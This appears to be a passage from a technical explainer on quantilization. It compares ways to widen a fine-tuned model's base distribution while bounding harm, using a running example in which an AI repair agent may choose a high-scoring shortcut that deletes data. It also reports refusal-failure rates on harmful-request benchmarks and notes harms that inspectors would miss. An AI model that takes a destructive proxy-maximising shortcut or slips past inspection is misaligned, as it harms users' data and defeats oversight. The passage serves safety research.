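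Any change to the base also requires a new estimate of C.

### Drawing more samples

Taking more samples and lowering q doesn't change the base distribution, so the estimate of its harm still holds. But a q small enough to return good actions nearly every time, about g, requires at least 1/g draws and allows up to 1/g times the base's harm. For the SFT checkpoint, 1/g is 1,000.

In the repair example, lowering q is the best remedy that needs no training, because it keeps the SFT checkpoint's ratio of 100 redesigns per shortcut. The other remedies matter when 1,000 draws per repair take too much compute, or when the operator hasn't tested enough to show that C is low enough for q = 0.001.

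### Temperature

A temperature T applied to whole actions raises every action's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 2, each probability is replaced by its square root before rescaling. The redesign's probability under the SFT checkpoint rises from 0.1% to 2.8%, and the shortcut's from 0.001% to 0.28%. The redesign becomes about 28 times as likely and the shortcut about 281 times as likely, so the ratio of the redesign's probability to the shortcut's falls from 100 to 10, below the pretrained model's 20.

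Sampling at temperature T changes the probability ratio r between two actions to r^(1/T), so a temperature above 1 makes the rarer action more likely relative to the other. When harmful actions are rarer than good ones, as they must be in any useful base distribution, raising the temperature increases the ratio of harmful to good actions. In this example, the SFT checkpoint loses its advantage over the pretrained model at a temperature of about 1.54.

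A milder temperature can still be useful to an operator with a small sampling budget. At T = 1.25, the redesign has a probability of 0.39% and the shortcut 0.0098%. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer returns the redesign 39% of the time, up from 10%. Its expected harm is just within the 1% limit, which leaves no room for error in the estimate of C.

Standard samplers apply temperature to each token. This is equivalent to applying it to whole actions only if the first token settles which repair follows and the rest of the text is certain. Otherwise, raising the temperature also adds mistakes in later tokens. Suppose a redesign needs 20 more tokens after the first, and at each step the right token has a probability of 99% and a single wrong alternative has 1%. At T = 2, the 99% drops to 91%, and the chance of getting all 20 right drops from 82% to 15%. The model starts a redesign 28 times as often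 but completes one only 5 times as often. A harmful shortcut that needs just two more tokens becomes 237 times as likely. Token-level temperature therefore shifts probability towards short harmful commands over long careful repairs even more than whole-action temperature does.

The evidence on token-level temperature comes from math problems. Dang and colleagues sampled their fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B checkpoints at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.6. High temperatures raised pass@k but lowered average accuracy. Min-p sampling, which combines a high temperature with a cutoff for unlikely tokens, did not remove this trade-off.

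### Mixing two models

The operator can also take a fixed share of the draws from the pretrained model and rank all the draws together. The base is then a mixture, and its expected harm is the weighted average of the two models' expected harms. This is the only change to the base whose expected harm the operator can calculate from existing estimates.

If one draw in eleven comes from the pretrained model, the redesign has a probability of 0.27% and the shortcut 0.01%. The table compares this mixture with the other options, using the smallest q that meets a 1% harm limit and is at least 0.01, the minimum the budget allows. The temperatures apply to whole actions.

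| Base | Redesigns per shortcut | q | Redesign returned | Expected harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint | 100 | 0.01 | 10% | 0.1% | 5.40 |
| SFT checkpoint, T = 1.25 | 40 | 0.01 | 39% | 1% | 6.51 |
| SFT checkpoint, T = 2 | 10 | 0.28 | 10% | 1% | 5.35 |
| Mixture, one draw in eleven pretrained | 27 | 0.01 | 27% | 1% | 6.04 |
| Pretrained model | 20 | 0.1 | 20% | 1% | 5.75 |

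The mixture scores lower than the milder temperature, but its figures don't depend on how mistakes build up over later tokens. Its ratio of redesigns to shortcuts always lies between the two models' ratios, so it never beats the SFT checkpoint when sampling takes little compute.

### More varied demonstrations

If the demonstrators rarely redesign anything, the most direct remedy is to add some who do. Suppose nine tenths of the demonstrations come from people who always patch, and one tenth from engineers who redesign half of their programs and take the shortcut once in 1,000 repairs. A model that copies this mixture faithfully redesigns 5% of programs and takes the shortcut 0.01% of the time. Redesigns are then 50 times as likely as under the SFT checkpoint, and shortcuts 10 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 would return a redesign 99.8% of the time, with an expected harm of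 0.2%.

The new source raised harm as well as coverage, so the operator needs a safety record for each group of demonstrators. The operator can also get redesigns from the pretrained model, which takes about 50 draws for each one, but any fault that the inspectors miss then enters the training data.

The two earlier experiments partly support this remedy, though neither measured harm. Board-game models trained on all the best moves kept more variety than models trained on only one, and varied survey answers brought narrowed models close to human variety.

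### GEM and TOFU

Other remedies keep the demonstrations and change the loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko compared two such losses with cross-entropy. GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization) is the existing loss meant to counter forgetting, and their own TOFU (tempered focal loss) is meant to counter both ignorance and forgetting.

GEM and cross-entropy both push up the demonstrated token's score with a strength of 1 minus its probability, but GEM takes that probability from a sharpened copy of the model's distribution, made by dividing all scores by a number β below 1. Suppose β is 0.8 and the model gives the demonstrated token 90% and one alternative 10%. The sharpened copy gives the demonstrated token 94%, so GEM pushes with a strength of 6%, compared with 10% for cross-entropy. Training stops when the sharpened copy matches the demonstrators, which leaves the model itself more varied than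 they are. If the demonstrators redesign 6% of programs, a perfectly trained GEM model redesigns 10%.

This is the distribution that a perfectly trained cross-entropy model would have at a temperature of 1/β, here 1.25. GEM's ideal endpoint therefore has the same weakness as raising the temperature, which multiplies the probability of rare harmful actions by a larger factor than that of more common good actions. Real fine-tuning stops before that endpoint, so GEM is not equivalent to a change of temperature in practice.

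TOFU multiplies GEM's push by a weight that depends on the probability p of the demonstrated token:

(1 − p)^γ − γ·p·(1 − p)^(γ−1)·ln p.

With γ = 3, the value used in the experiments, the weight is 1.29 at p = 10%, 0.38 at p = 50% and 0.004 at p = 90%. Training therefore gives almost no weight to tokens that the model already predicts well and concentrates on the less common patterns in the data.

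In all six models fine-tuned on Alpaca, the GEM and TOFU losses kept more variety than cross-entropy. For the Mistral model, word overlap between responses to short instructions was 28 with GEM and 21 with TOFU, compared with 45 with cross-entropy. Average quality ratings fell slightly, from 4.2 out of 5 with cross-entropy to 4.1 with GEM and 4.0 with TOFU. Another loss, λ-PR, cut the overlap to 3, but its responses were rated 2.0, far below the pretrained model's 3.8.

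The researchers also fine-tuned three mathematics models on 100,000 worked solutions and drew 16 answers per problem. TOFU had a higher pass@16 than cross-entropy in all nine combinations of model and test set, by 1.2 to 7.7 percentage points. GEM had a lower pass@16 than cross-entropy for all three models on GSM8K. TOFU's average success rate was usually lower than cross-entropy's, and for one model on GSM8K it dropped from 60% to 47%. Sampling temperature confounds the comparison, because the researchers sampled the cross-entropy models at a temperature of 1 and the others at 0.3.

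### What the safety tests of TOFU measure

Klypa and Cherednichenko also tested whether the extra variety made models less safe. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from Malicious Instruct and 100 from HarmBench, and drew ten answers to each request at a temperature of 1. The table shows how often the two models with built-in safety training failed to refuse. The focal loss results use only the part of TOFU that reweights tokens.

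| Loss | Qwen-3-8B, Malicious Instruct | Phi-4, Malicious Instruct | Qwen-3-8B, HarmBench | Phi-4, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.4% | 49.3% | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| Focal loss | 54.3% | 52.8% | 79.2% | 81.2% |
| GEM | 61.9% | 56.7% | 83.4% | 82.2% |
| TOFU | 56.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% | 81.7% |

Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU does not increase unsafe answers in these models. But its rates on Malicious Instruct are 2.4 and 3.1 points higher than cross-entropy's, and on HarmBench its rate is 2.7 points lower for one model and 2.3 points higher for the other. With only 100 requests in each set, differences this small may be due to chance. GEM's increase of about 7.5 points on Malicious Instruct is harder to attribute to chance because it appears in both models. The other four models failed to refuse at least 86% of requests with every loss, so their rates had little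 room to rise.

TOFU's increases on Malicious Instruct amount to a factor of about 1.05. Even a small gain in coverage would outweigh an increase of that size, but failures that occur half the time are a poor guide to rare ones. At GEM's ideal endpoint, a refusal rate of 50% would not change, while an action with a probability of one in 100,000 could become ten times more likely. The operator therefore has to look for rare harms directly. The tests also compare fine-tuned models only with each other and, like the Olmo 3 safety tests, cover only harmful requests.

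### LP-SFT

GEM and TOFU limit how confident the model becomes. *LP-SFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) instead protects the alternatives that the pretrained model considered plausible. At each position, it takes the pretrained model's ten most probable tokens and removes the demonstrated one. It adds a penalty to cross-entropy if the probabilities of the remaining tokens change relative to each other. Their combined probability can still fall freely, so the penalty does not stop the model from learning the demonstrated token.

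In the repair example, suppose the four repairs are single tokens and the pretrained model is trained on patches until the patch has a probability of 99%. If the method perfectly preserves the proportions among the other three repairs, the redesign ends at 0.029% and the shortcut at 0.0014%. Both are 70 times less likely than before, and the redesign is still 20 times as likely as the shortcut. The penalty doesn't distinguish good alternatives from harmful ones, so this ratio improves only if the demonstrations include redesigns.

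The penalty also weights alternatives by their pretrained probability, so it does little to protect rare ones. For example, halving the redesign's share of the alternatives would add only about 0.006 to the loss.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a mixture of mathematics, code and general instructions. The table gives its scores on two mathematics tests and one programming test.

| Model | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@16 | AIME, pass@32 | HumanEval+, pass@10 |
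|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.5% | 89.4% | 26.1% | 93.3% |
| Cross-entropy | 51.6% | 85.8% | 21.7% | 88.5% |
| GEM | 47.9% | 85.8% | 22.2% | 86.3% |
| LP-SFT | 64.2% | 89.2% | 27.8% | 90.3% |

LP-SFT recovered most of what cross-entropy lost, while GEM did about as well as cross-entropy or worse. The starting model was better than the fine-tuned versions on most of these tests, so here LP-SFT mainly limited the damage from fine-tuning.

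Wang and colleagues also counted how many alternatives disappeared after fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions. Of the tokens to which the pretrained model gave a probability of at least 5%, cross-entropy training left between 3.7% and 13.3% with a probability below 0.1%, depending on the model. With LP-SFT, that share was only 0.8% to 1.8%. This count would not include the redesign, which has a probability of 2%.

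LP-SFT depends on the quality of the pretrained model. After the same fine-tuning on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B had a pass@16 on MATH-500 of 42.0% with LP-SFT and 45.8% with cross-entropy. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models have more reliable preferences to preserve. Their benchmarks cover mathematics, code and general knowledge, but not harm.

### Spectrum Tuning

A more thorough change is to train the model on distributions of answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training example contains a task description followed by many outputs from the same source in random order. The loss applies only to the outputs. When the model predicts the first output, it has seen only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over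 everything that fits. By predicting later outputs, it learns to adjust to the examples it has seen.

Sorensen and colleagues tested the resulting models on 22 tasks with many checkable answers, such as naming a prime number or a make and model of car. They drew 100 outputs per task and counted the distinct valid ones. With only a description as the prompt, Gemma-3-12b produced 40.5 distinct valid outputs after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 6.2 for the better of its pretrained and released instruction-tuned versions. The figures were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen3-14B, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama-3.1-8B.

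Much of this advantage over the pretrained models disappears when the prompt includes examples. Averaged over the three families, the pretrained models produced 5.8 distinct valid outputs with a description alone and 44.2 with three examples added. The tuned models produced 36.7 and 49.2. An operator who can write good examples may get most of the benefit from a pretrained model without training it. The training data still mattered, since models that used the same format without training on it produced only 8.7 and 29.1.

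Spectrum Tuning has a serious drawback for the harm bound, because it gives no reason to expect the reduction in harm that made the SFT checkpoint attractive. It starts from the pretrained model and trains it to follow any description regardless of content, and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that safety guardrails need more work. The tuned models also follow precise instructions much less well than released chat models. On IFEval, the tuned Gemma model scored 41% and the chat version 81%. An operator may find the training format more useful than the finished models, because they could use it to present several checked repairs of the same program together.

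### Averaging early and late checkpoints

If training went on too long, the operator can combine an early checkpoint that has good coverage with a late one that is more accurate. Dang and colleagues did this by averaging all the weights of the two models, taking the early checkpoint from the end of the first pass through the data. This technique, WiSE-FT, had earlier made image classifiers more robust.

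For the small Gemma and Qwen models, the averaged model could beat the last checkpoint on pass@1 and the early checkpoint on pass@k. On GSM8K, no Gemma checkpoint sampled at high temperature matched the pass@k of the final averaged model. Averaging and a temperature of 1.5 both made error rates more even across problems, but averaging lowered the mean error rate, while the temperature of 1.5 raised it.

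In one test that resembles quantilization, Dang and colleagues drew many solutions from each Gemma model on MATH-500 and used a separate reward model to choose one. The averaged model did 5–7% better than the last checkpoint, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Averaging also improved pass@1 and pass@k for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition problems, but none of the tests measured harm.

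Averaging the weights of two models gives a new network whose expected harm is hard to predict and may be higher or lower than that of either original, whereas mixing their outputs gives the average of their expected harms. An early checkpoint may also retain more of the pretrained model's harmful behaviour. The operator therefore has to estimate C again from complete actions sampled from the averaged model.

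### Choosing a checkpoint by coverage

Sometimes training has already produced a good checkpoint, and the problem is recognizing it. Developers usually pick the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations, but this method picks a poor one in Chen and colleagues' graph task, where coverage worsened while KL divergence kept improving.

Since nobody can compute the coverage profile itself, Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares the checkpoints with each other:

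1. Choose a scale N and compute the probability that each checkpoint gives to each held-out demonstration.
2. For every pair of checkpoints, find the share of demonstrations to which the second gives at least N times the probability that the first does.
3. Record each checkpoint's largest share against any rival, and choose the checkpoint for which this figure is smallest.

Suppose 1% of the held-out demonstrations are redesigns and the rest are patches. An early checkpoint assigns 90% probability to patches and 1% to redesigns, while a late one assigns 99% and 0.05%. The late checkpoint has the lower average loss, 0.086 against 0.150, because patches make up most of the demonstrations. At N = 10, however, the late checkpoint has a share of 1%, because the early one makes every redesign 20 times more likely. The early checkpoint has a share of zero, so it ranks higher on this measure.

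In the graph task, the tournament chose checkpoints with a better pass@N than the checkpoint with the lowest KL divergence. The method needs no new samples and nobody to judge outputs, but its theoretical guarantee includes an error term that can be larger than a rare action's share of the demonstrations. It can't detect the loss of actions missing from the held-out set, so the operator may need to add redesigns to that set. The tournament also doesn't measure harm, so the winner may be an early checkpoint that still takes the shortcut fairly often, and the operator has to compare g/C before accepting it.

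### Asking a person

The last option is to keep the narrow base and ask a person for help when no candidate's proxy utility is high enough. The cautious imitator described earlier instead asks for help when its models of the demonstrator leave probability unassigned.

Suppose the patch scores 5 on the 95% of programs where it works and 1 on the rest. The operator runs a 0.1-quantilizer on the SFT checkpoint and sends any program whose chosen repair scores below 4 to an engineer. The engineer handles about 5% of programs, and the quantilizer repairs the others without a redesign. This takes little of the engineer's time when the common action is usually good enough, but if every program needed a redesign, the engineer would handle nearly all of them.

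Deferring does not weaken the bound. The system takes each action itself at most as often as the quantilizer would have, so

expected harm ≤ C/q + d × (the engineer's expected harm on those tasks),

where d is the share of tasks that go to the engineer. With C = 0.001%, q = 0.1, d = 5% and an expected harm of 0.1% for the engineer, the total is at most 0.015%. The last figure has to come from the difficult programs, on which people may make more mistakes than usual.

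The bound holds only if the system stops after a low score. If it kept running the quantilizer until a repair passed the threshold, it would return only redesigns and shortcuts on the difficult programs. Shortcuts would make up 0.99% of its repairs there, which is 99 times the quantilizer's usual rate.

A low-score threshold misses the destructive shortcut, which has the highest score, so the operator can also have the engineer inspect repairs with unusually high scores. This adds little work because only about one repair in 100 scores above the patch on the ordinary programs. An inspector can see that a repair deletes data, but harms that no inspector would notice are still limited only by C/q.
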